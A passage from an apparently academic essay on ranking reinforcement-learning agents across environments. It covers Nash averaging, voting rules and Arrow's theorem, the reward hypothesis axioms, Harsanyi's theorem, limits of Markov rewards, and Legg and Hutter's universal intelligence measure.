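| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Nash averaging still ranks the generalist, D, last. This is reasonable, because an agent that picked one of the three specialists at random before each episode would have an expected score of 0.5 in every environment, and so would Pareto-dominate D. But in a third of its episodes, this agent would use the specialist worst suited to the environment, with an expected score of only 0.1. Someone who wants to avoid such episodes may still prefer D, and a ranking based on expected scores cannot reflect that preference.

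Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, after rescaling the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. The agents included a human player and a program that acted at random. The human tied for first place with the best learning agents. They suggest that learning agents had seemed better than humans because the set contained too many games that suited the agents and too few that tested specifically human skills.

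The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. In any equilibrium, all the agents that the first player chooses with positive probability must have the same expected score, so the method produces a tie for first place whenever it uses more than one agent. The tie does show that on some mixture of these games, no agent in the set did better than the human.

According to the paper, Nash averaging can detect a difference between two environments only if some agent in the data reveals it, and users cannot adjust the weights if they disagree with them. A tiny change in the results can also make the probabilities jump. In one of the paper's three-agent examples, such a change moves the equilibrium from an even split between two agents to all the probability on one of them.

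*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* found some of these problems in practice when it applied Nash averaging to eight agents on the same 54 games. The equilibrium gave weight to only four games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. Four agents tied for first place, and results from the other 50 games had no effect on any agent's score. Without rescaling, the method would have put all the weight on Skiing, because its scores are large negative numbers.

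The paper then added a human player and a random agent. The equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout was among the original four, and the human replaced one of the agents that had tied for first. The ranking in the running example also changes when an agent is removed. Without C, the probabilities of the three environments become about 0.33, 0.21 and 0.46, and D, which was behind A and B, ties with them at 0.45, although none of their scores in the individual environments has changed.

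Nash averaging also gives the same score to two agents that differ only in games with zero probability, even if one agent dominates the other. It is therefore not a monotone score, and as a reward for generalising, it would fail even the weak requirement that clear improvements raise the score.

Researchers disagree about whether a ranking method should ignore copies of a task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that ignoring copies leaves evaluators no way to give an important task more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that copies should be ignored. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, anyone can submit a prompt any number of times, so someone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

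Nash averaging works only for games between two players with exactly opposed interests. Marris and colleagues argue that a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena is better described as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses a prompt. Such games can have many unrelated Nash equilibria, and there is no practical way to pick one consistently. Their method uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be coordinated and no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. A choice's rating is the expected gain from committing to it, which is zero or negative. The method makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats this for the rest.

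Marris and colleagues prove that these ratings always exist, are unique and do not change when someone adds copies. In the running example, A, B and C would have a rating of 0 and D, the generalist, would again be last with −0.05. The method guarantees only that an agent rates at least as high as any agent it dominates. The two may tie, so these ratings, like Nash averaging, can fail to reward improvement.

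### Voting rules and what they give up

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* proposes going back to rankings and choosing a voting rule knowing which of Arrow's conditions it breaks. Evaluators then don't need to put scores on a common scale, and they can give a task more weight by giving it more votes.

The paper applied nine voting rules to the eight Atari agents. Although the agents ranked in a different order in each of the 54 games, Rainbow beat each of the others in a majority of games, and all nine rules put it first. Only A3C changed its position relative to the others from rule to rule. By Arrow's theorem, every rule must fail for some combination of rankings, but the theorem doesn't establish how often those combinations occur.

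Rofin and colleagues measured how often rules break the independence condition on two language benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems). In each of 50 runs, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. One of the rules they compared, the Copeland rule, ranks each system by the number of others it beats in majority votes minus the number that beat it.

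| Rule | Average number of changes, GLUE | Average number of changes, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.76 | 0.90 |
| Borda | 7.96 | 5.38 |

The average compares two systems using only their own scores, so other systems' scores can't change their order. The voting rules don't need scores to be comparable across environments, but their rankings are less stable.

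Another option is to give up the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* favours maximal lotteries, a method that gives each agent a probability. If one agent is drawn with these probabilities and a rival with any others, the rival doesn't win more votes on average. In the running example, A, B and C get 1/3 each and D gets zero, which leaves the cycle unresolved. The result is robust to copies of an agent but not of an environment. If environment 1 is counted twice, A beats C and D by three votes to one and ties with B, so no agent beats A any longer.

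The same paper offers a rare test of whether an overall ranking predicts new results. It used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, each played by seven people. Each rule ranked the players from 28,049 games and then predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000. Over 50 random splits of the games, Copeland made the fewest errors, and Borda made more than Elo, the rating system used in chess. All the games were Diplomacy, so the test covered new line-ups of players but not new environments.

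### When the rankings fit together

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Real environments may have enough in common that the troublesome combinations never arise. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns that rule out cycles.

The best known is single-peakedness. For example, suppose driving agents are arranged from slowest to fastest and tested on roads that range from icy to dry. Each road has a best speed, and agents do worse the further they are from it in either direction. The best agent differs between roads, but the same ordering of agents works for all of them. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the preferences of an odd number of voters fit such a pattern, majority voting never produces a cycle. Majority voting then also meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first.

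The running example does not fit. Of any three agents on such a line, the middle one can never be the worst of the three. But B is the worst of A, B and C in environment 1, C is the worst in environment 2 and A is the worst in environment 3, so none of them can go in the middle.

The second pattern, group separability, requires that we can split any set of agents into two groups so that every voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is higher. With an odd number of voters, this too guarantees a consistent majority ranking. In the third pattern, near-consensus, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of agents. This allows at most two different rankings in total, so the Atari results, with 54 different rankings from 54 games, are far from it.

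Gordienko and colleagues tested how common these patterns are by combining 83 groups of language models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. For each setting, they checked whether the metrics' rankings fitted the pattern in all 57 MMLU subjects.

| Pattern | Settings in which it held for all 57 subjects |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 1,426 (40.9%) |
| Group-separable | 1,208 (34.7%) |
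| Near-consensus | 461 (13.2%) |
| At least one of the three | 1,620 (46.5%) |

These figures provide little evidence about agreement between environments, because the voters were metrics within one subject, such as accuracy and speed. The study did not test whether the 57 subjects' own rankings fitted a common line. Four of the six metrics were also slightly different ways of counting correct answers. The rankings were single-peaked throughout in 411 of 415 settings where the set contained only these metrics, but in 1,015 of 3,071 where it included speed or length of output. Of the 83 groups of models, 60 were small random selections of three to five. Of the 42 sets of metrics, 16 contained an even number, which Black's theorem does not cover.

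The patterns guarantee a consistent ranking, but one can also occur without them. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the rankings within a subject were single-peaked in only 40% of cases, yet majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81%. In further tests on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four fit any of the three patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. In another 21, one model beat all the others although the full ranking contained a conflict. Outright failure seems to be less common than one might expect from the theorem, at least when the voters are metrics.

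Agents may be harder to rank consistently across environments chosen to test generalisation. Gordienko and colleagues credit Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) with applying Arrow's theorem to multi-task benchmarks and highlighting a trade-off between diversity and stability. In the extreme case where every environment produces the same ranking, any reasonable rule gives a stable result, but a second environment adds nothing to the ranking. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent generalises will look for environments that demand different skills, and these are the most likely to produce different rankings.

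## Under what conditions would a single reward for generalising exist?

A weighted average of environment scores ranks agents consistently, but to train an agent on it, someone has to turn it into a reward.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives five conditions, called axioms, under which this is true. It proves that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, can express a preference exactly when the preference meets all five.

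The axioms are about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is everything the agent observes and does in an episode. An agent that faces many environments produces a lottery, since chance picks an environment and the agent then plays an episode there. Preferring a broad agent to a narrow one means preferring the broad agent's lottery. For now, each environment in the running example has a probability of 1/3, and each history records which environment it took place in.

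*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language whose meaning lies in preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know which outcomes the reward function ranks above others, and two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preferences. We therefore need to examine whether the preference for broad ability has a form that a reward can express.

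### Four axioms and a single utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when a single scale of value exists. If preferences meet four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), we can give each history a number, its utility, so that one lottery over histories is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The preferences determine these utilities except for the zero point and the unit.

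Completeness requires every pair of lotteries to be ranked, either with one above the other or as equally good. The XLand criteria break this axiom because they leave some pairs of agents unranked. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, warn that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey the axioms, whether or not that is appropriate. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, similarly argue that there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better, because they live in different niches.

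This seems right about evolution, which never requires a choice between A and D. A company that can release only one agent must choose, but picking A under that pressure doesn't show that anyone thinks A is better. If the company would still have no view on which is better after a small improvement to A, then it did not consider A and D equally good, and its preferences are incomplete.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Preferring whichever agent wins in more environments creates such a cycle among A, B and C, so someone who switched to the preferred agent after each comparison would never settle on one.

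Independence is harder to satisfy. It requires that if we prefer one lottery to another, we still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Suppose a designer wants the highest average score, provided that the agent's expected score is at least 0.25 in every environment. D meets this condition but A scores 0.1 in environment 3, so the designer prefers D. Now suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether C plays instead.

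| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D or C, by coin toss | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0.475 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both mixtures meet the condition, and the one with A has the higher average, so the designer now prefers it. This reverses the designer's earlier preference, so no utility can represent it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example, and Hamidi and Deacon argue that many biological goals have this form. Body temperature, for example, has to stay within lethal limits, so it is a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

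Independence is a more reasonable demand on a preference for broad ability when a single outcome matters than when an average does. Once the coin has landed, only one agent plays. If it is A in environment 3, the score is 0.1, and the fact that C might have played doesn't improve it. A patient who receives a single treatment has good reason to see it this way. A hospital that counts recoveries over a year may care more about the average for each group of patients, and on that view mixing A with C helps.

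Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Continuity fails if avoiding catastrophic failure ranks above everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalise this priority as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the catastrophic outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Let X be a safe agent that scores 0.9 in every environment, Y a safe agent that scores 0.1 in every environment, and Z the catastrophe. Any lottery between X and Z that includes some chance of Z is worse than Y. A lottery with no chance of Z is just X, which is better than Y, so no lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

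Without the continuity axiom, a single number is not enough. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences which meet the other three axioms still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first entries, and look at later entries only to break ties. With one catastrophic outcome, Shakerinava and colleagues need two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward.

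Under this priority, no gain in ability can justify even a one-in-a-billion increase in risk, and the second number matters only when two agents are exactly equally safe. A large finite penalty avoids this and restores continuity. If a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 points, a gain of 0.1 in ordinary score can justify an added risk of up to about one in 10,000. Many people who say that safety comes first might accept a figure like this if pressed, in which case they don't hold the absolute priority that breaks the axiom.

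### Paying the utility out step by step

If preferences meet these four axioms, a reward of a kind already exists. At each step, we pay the agent the increase in utility that the step brings:

r(step; history so far) = u(history so far, then step) − u(history so far).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, the reward for each step depends on everything before it, so computing it may require a complete memory of the episode.

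The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Take two histories, X and Y, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the preference for X over Y to keep the same strength or weaken by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t. With γ(t) = 1, for instance, someone who has equal chances of X and Y should not care which of the two the extra step delays. If preferences meet all five axioms, there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

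u(t, then history) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(history).

This is more general than the usual return, because the discount may vary from step to step.

A preference for avoiding low scores can break the fifth axiom. Suppose the utility of an episode is the natural logarithm of its final score, so a gain adds more utility when the score is low. Every agent starts with a score of 0.1, and step t earns 0.4.

| Later gain | Added utility without step t | Added utility after step t | Ratio |
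|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.61 (from 0.1 to 0.5) | 0.59 (from 0.5 to 0.9) | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 (from 0.1 to 0.2) | 0.18 (from 0.5 to 0.6) | 0.26 |

The axiom allows only one ratio for step t, so no Markov reward can express this utility. But if the agent's observation includes its running total, the reward can depend on that total and be smaller for later gains. A goal can therefore break the fifth axiom merely because the agent observes too little.

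### What Harsanyi's theorem costs a generalist

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns how to combine the preferences of several people into one preference for the group. As with Arrow's theorem, we can put environments in the place of people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in a form that suits reinforcement learning. Translated into environments, its assumptions are:

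- Each environment ranks lotteries by a utility that meets the four axioms. Here, that utility is the environment score.
- The overall preference also meets the four axioms.
- If two agents have the same expected score in every environment, they are equally good overall. This condition is Pareto indifference.

The overall score must then be a weighted sum,

overall score = c + w₁ · (score in environment 1) + w₂ · (score in environment 2) + …,

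with fixed weights. The reasoning is short. By Pareto indifference, only the expected scores matter. If a coin toss decides which of two agents plays, the expected score in each environment lies halfway between theirs. By the four axioms, so does the overall score. The same is true for a coin with any bias, and only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves like this for every pair of agents and every coin.

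Pareto indifference alone permits negative weights. Pitis allows them because a group may want to count a sociopathic member's preferences in reverse. We want positive weights for environments, and we get them if we also require that an agent rank above any agent it Pareto-dominates.

D cannot come first under any non-negative weights that sum to 1. In each environment, the scores of A, B and C add up to 1.5, so the three specialists' overall scores average 0.5. At least one of them must therefore score 0.5 or more, while D always scores 0.45. Weights of −1/3 would put D first, but only because negative weights reward low scores.

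The theorem allows some generalists to come first. With equal weights, a generalist that scored 0.55 in every environment would do so. But a weighted sum never puts a generalist first if a random mixture of specialists does better in every environment, and such a mixture exists for D.

### Two ways to reward even performance

A designer who still wants D to win can use a concave function, one that rises more slowly at higher scores, such as the logarithm. It matters a great deal whether the designer applies it before or after averaging over episodes.

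We can take the logarithm of each episode's score and then average, which gives the expected utility of scores, or average the scores in each environment and then take the logarithm, which gives the utility of expected scores. The two methods agree if A, B, C and D always get exactly the scores in the original table. The logarithms then add up over the three environments to −2.40 for D and −3.10 for each specialist, so D comes first.

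They disagree once chance affects the scores. The next table adds a random mixture, which picks A, B or C with equal probability before each episode, and a new agent, E. In every environment, E scores 0.9 in half of its episodes and 0.1 in the other half.

| Agent | Average score | Sum of expected logarithms | Sum of logarithms of expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.5 | −3.10 | −3.10 |
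| D | 0.45 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| Random mixture | 0.5 | −3.10 | −2.08 |
| E | 0.5 | −3.61 | −2.08 |

The expected logarithm ranks D first but puts E last, below the specialists, even though E is equally able in every environment and its results vary only by luck. This method rewards an agent for avoiding low scores wherever they occur, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for being broad. Also, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of a zero score would outweigh everything else and break continuity again, unless we first add a small constant to every score.

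The expected logarithm is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem because it is also a weighted sum, though of expected logarithms rather than expected scores. The proof that D cannot win therefore depends on measuring success in each environment by the expected score, and a designer can choose a different measure.

The utility of expected scores is different. It ranks the random mixture above D and also above A, B and C, of which the mixture consists. No expected sum of rewards can do this. For a Markov reward R, the expected return of a policy is

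expected return = Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use these frequencies to check whether a reward for a given task exists. If we pick a policy at random before each episode, the frequencies are the average of the frequencies of the policies we picked from, and so the expected return is the average of their returns. The mixture can never earn more than the best of A, B and C. Giving the reward a memory doesn't help, because the probabilities of whole histories average in the same way.

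Some theorems about combining preferences do allow a concave function of each person's value. Pitis traces their axioms to the economist Gérard Debreu and explains that the theorems are consistent with Harsanyi's because the function must be linear if the individual and overall values are both von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A designer who prefers the mixture has to give up the requirement that both be such utilities, and so can't hope to train on an ordinary reward alone.

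Another way to reward breadth with one number is to make the episode longer. Suppose each episode takes the agent through all three environments in turn and ends with a reward equal to its lowest score. A, B and C each earn 0.1, and D earns 0.45. A mixture that picks a new specialist for each environment earns 0.23 on average. D now ranks first under an ordinary expected reward, because each history covers all three environments. But this method too penalises bad luck, and the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode. It would also be impractical for a family of environments as large as XLand.

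### Goals that no Markov reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies a single environment with several rewards. Several environments fit this setting if we treat them as parts of one large environment, where the first random event selects the part and each part has its own reward that is zero elsewhere. The paper proves that one Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining expected returns only if the rule ranks policies as some weighted sum of those returns would. Ranking policies by their worst return fails this test unless one of the returns is never higher than any of the others. Counting how many returns reach a threshold also fails, except in trivial cases. This counting rule is close to XLand's aim of being competent on as many tasks as possible.

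These results apply when the reward has to put all policies in the right order. If it only has to make one chosen policy the best, and that policy picks a fixed action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. For example, we could give the agent a point whenever it acts as the chosen policy would. This is of little use, because we would already have to know the policy. Skalse and Abate require the full order because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies it does find.

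They also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, no Markov reward can reproduce the logarithm of a return across all possible histories. A Markov reward may still do so in a single environment. If only one path leads to each state, the state reveals the whole history, so the reward can depend on that history. But building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would no longer lead to the same behaviour in a different one, which is a serious drawback for generalisation.

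Abel and colleagues show that a Markov reward can fail even on very simple tasks. In one of their examples, an agent alternates between two rooms and can use a hammer or a saw in each. The designer wants it to use a different tool in each room and doesn't care which tool it uses where. A Markov reward assigns a number to each tool in each room.

| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
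| 1 | Hammer | Saw | Yes |
| 2 | Saw | Hammer | Yes |
| 3 | Hammer | Hammer | No |
| 4 | Saw | Saw | No |

Policies 1 and 2 together use each tool once in each room, and so do policies 3 and 4, so the two pairs have the same total return. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because their total would then be higher. Memory solves this problem too, because an agent that can observe which tool it used last can be rewarded for switching.

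Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the rest. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. But Abel and Ho overstate the result when they informally restate it as saying that every finite environment contains a task that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can make either action best or make them equal, which covers every possible task.

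Richer kinds of reward can express more. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that a Markov reward cannot produce but a reward machine, which keeps a limited record of past events, can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward made of several numbers that picks out that set.

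A task may need different rewards in different environments. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a Markov reward can express the task in each of several environments, but no single Markov reward expresses it in all of them. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward, if one exists, for a finite set of known environments with the same states and actions. The algorithm doesn't help with environments that the designer doesn't know.

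Skalse and Abate give a natural example of such a task: the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. Suppose one environment has a bridge that the agent can cross in both directions, and another has a bridge that it can cross only once. Crossing and staying on the far side fails the task only in the second environment. But the agent visits the same states and takes the same actions in both, so a Markov reward function gives it the same reward. The designer could include the state of the bridge in the observation, but would need to foresee that bridges matter.

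Different discount factors can also prevent a common reward. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted sums gives these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
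| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount factors, no overall preference can in general satisfy both the four axioms and Pareto indifference while also staying consistent over time and ignoring the past.

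The solution is to let the weights change with history. After each day, we multiply the weight of each objective by its own discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then on the second day the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, compared with 2.68 for one more day of play, so the agent keeps to its plan. This requires only one extra number per objective.

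The conflict arises when both objectives apply in the same episode. If each episode takes place in one environment and the discount factor may differ between environments, we can add up the environments' scores. A robot serving an impatient user and a patient one in the same kitchen is more likely to face this conflict than an agent that plays short games in some episodes and long ones in others.

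### When one policy is best everywhere

All of these difficulties involve trade-offs between environments. Choosing the best policy involves no such trade-off if a benchmark follows Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, which says that one policy should be optimal in all of the benchmark's environments. That policy dominates every policy that does not match it everywhere, so it maximises every monotone score, whatever weights the score uses. It also maximises the worst-case score, although other policies may tie with it.

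In the running example, an agent that can see which environment it is in could play like A in environment 1, like B in environment 2 and like C in environment 3, and so score 0.9 in all of them.

Irpan and Song compare this with image recognition, where changing the brightness of a photograph of a dog doesn't turn it into a cat, so one classifier can label every version correctly. Likewise, changing the background textures of a game doesn't change the best move. The principle also holds if the environments differ only in the agent's starting position and the agent can observe where it is, so a policy that is optimal from every starting position is optimal in each environment.

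If the environments differ in something hidden, such as gravity, the agent has to infer it. One method, which Irpan and Song credit to Yu and colleagues (2017), trains a policy with the true values and then uses a second model to estimate those values from the agent's recent states and actions. But the agent needs time to make this estimate. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in another, and nothing tells the agent which environment it is in. No policy can open the correct door first in both, so even a perfect agent faces a trade-off on its first attempt.

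Unchanged optimality also doesn't determine how policies below the best one rank. An agent that is still learning may have to move through policies like A and D, and the weights affect which of them training favours. The principle doesn't guarantee that training will find the policy that is best everywhere, either. Irpan and Song point out that a policy can have the highest possible average in the training environments and still fall short across the whole family. An agent that has memorised perfect play in every training environment earns the same training reward as one that would also play perfectly in all the others.

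## Who decides which environments count, and by how much?

If no policy is best in every environment, someone must choose the weights for the weighted sum of scores that Harsanyi's theorem requires. In the running example, the weights decide which specialist wins. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three environments, A wins with a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62. Rearranging these weights can make B or C the winner.

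| Weights on environments 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Someone who knows where an agent will work can weight each environment by how often the agent will probably encounter it. If the robot chef will cook mostly in small flats, small flats should count most. A developer who wants general ability doesn't know this, so researchers have looked for weights that don't depend on a particular user.

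### Equal weights for every possible problem

Counting every possible problem equally is the simplest weighting, but it makes all search methods do equally well on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997, in a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In their setting, a method tries options one at a time from a finite set, and each option has an unknown score from a finite range. The theorem holds when every possible assignment of scores to options counts equally, no method tries an option twice, and only the scores a method finds matter.

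Prediction works the same way. Suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Any first two digits can be followed by either 0 or 1, so every prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. But if 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six strings 1/12 each, the rule "repeat the second digit" is right 2/3 of the time and the opposite rule only 1/3.

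The argument also applies to agents that act for a fixed number of steps. If every possible way an environment could respond to their actions counts equally, all rewards are equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does.

Some critics have concluded from the theorem that no measure of general ability can exist. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight environments equally. They also point out that equal weights are impossible when there are infinitely many environments. But the theorem does show that one agent can be better than another on average only if some problems count for more than others, so an agent's general ability is undefined until someone chooses the weights.

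### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure for humans, animals and machines. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Environments may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
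- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The limit of 1 puts all environments on a common scale by stipulation.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

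A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it excels at one fairly complex game but misses even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

This is a good reason to think a single number for generality exists. All the weights are positive, so an agent that does better in one environment and no worse in the others gets a higher score. The score is also the expected return if the environment is drawn at random with the weights as probabilities (any leftover probability gives zero reward), so an ordinary reward can express it. In theory, the perfect agent is AIXI, which always picks the action with the highest expected reward under these weights.

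However, nobody can calculate Υ. We can find short programs that produce a given output, but to prove that one is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits these numbers and continues with 58. An agent that favours simple explanations should do well on average, and the weights reward it for this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that the razor is advice about what to believe, while the weights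 also determine how much each environment matters. A patient with a complicated illness may agree that simple explanations are usually right but still not want doctors to be judged mainly on simple cases.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity needs a reference machine, a fixed universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This constant, harmless for many purposes, matters here because complexity is in the exponent of each environment's weight. A difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but expect little effect on highly capable agents as long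 as the machine is simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. In one environment they describe, the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all computable environments share the remaining 0.001 in the usual way, an agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and any agent whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so these are legitimate universal weights.

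An AIXI that is perfect under one machine can score almost zero under another if its first action is wrong. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, Leike and Hutter construct weights under which it scores almost as high as any policy can. They put a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

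One response is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate with a short program. This does not exclude all the bad cases. In the construction that punishes deviation, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one if the agent is to keep to the policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so. The standard machine's program for imitating the rigged one has to contain the policy, but "do nothing" is a short policy. Leike and Hutter also note that someone still has to choose the standard machine. They report that Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they imitate each other, but no such distribution exists.

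These constructions are deliberately perverse. They don't show that choosing between two sensible machines would make much difference when comparing two sensible agents. Legg and Hutter expect that it wouldn't, and they may be right. But nobody has proved it, and deciding what counts as sensible requires a judgement that the formula was meant to replace.

Using Pareto dominance instead of weights does not help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other over all computable environments. Any rival to policy X must act differently from X at some point. There is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as X does and nothing to any other. The rival does worse than X there, so it does not dominate X. Dominance can therefore rank agents only after someone has excluded some environments, which amounts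 to giving them a weight of zero.

### Natural environments and computable tests

A more practical answer is to count only environments like those we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. For example, a real self-driving system would be a safer driver than AIXI, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

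This restriction excludes heaven and hell, since nothing on Earth resembles them, and the no-free-lunch theorem no longer applies. But we still have to choose weights for the remaining environments. If we weight them by how often agents meet them, a rare emergency gets almost no weight, even though a designer may care about it most. Weighting them by importance instead requires us to decide whose interests count.

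Other proposals try to make universal intelligence computable. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time, such as Levin's Kt complexity, and testing agents on a large sample of environments. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses Levin's measure to grade puzzles. The puzzle a, d, g, j (answer m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer g) has a complexity of 12. The test uses only puzzles in which one answer is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. That is an improvement, but test-takers only complete patterns and never act in an environment. A computable measure of simplicity also doesn't show that simple environments should count for more.

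### Counting what an agent started with

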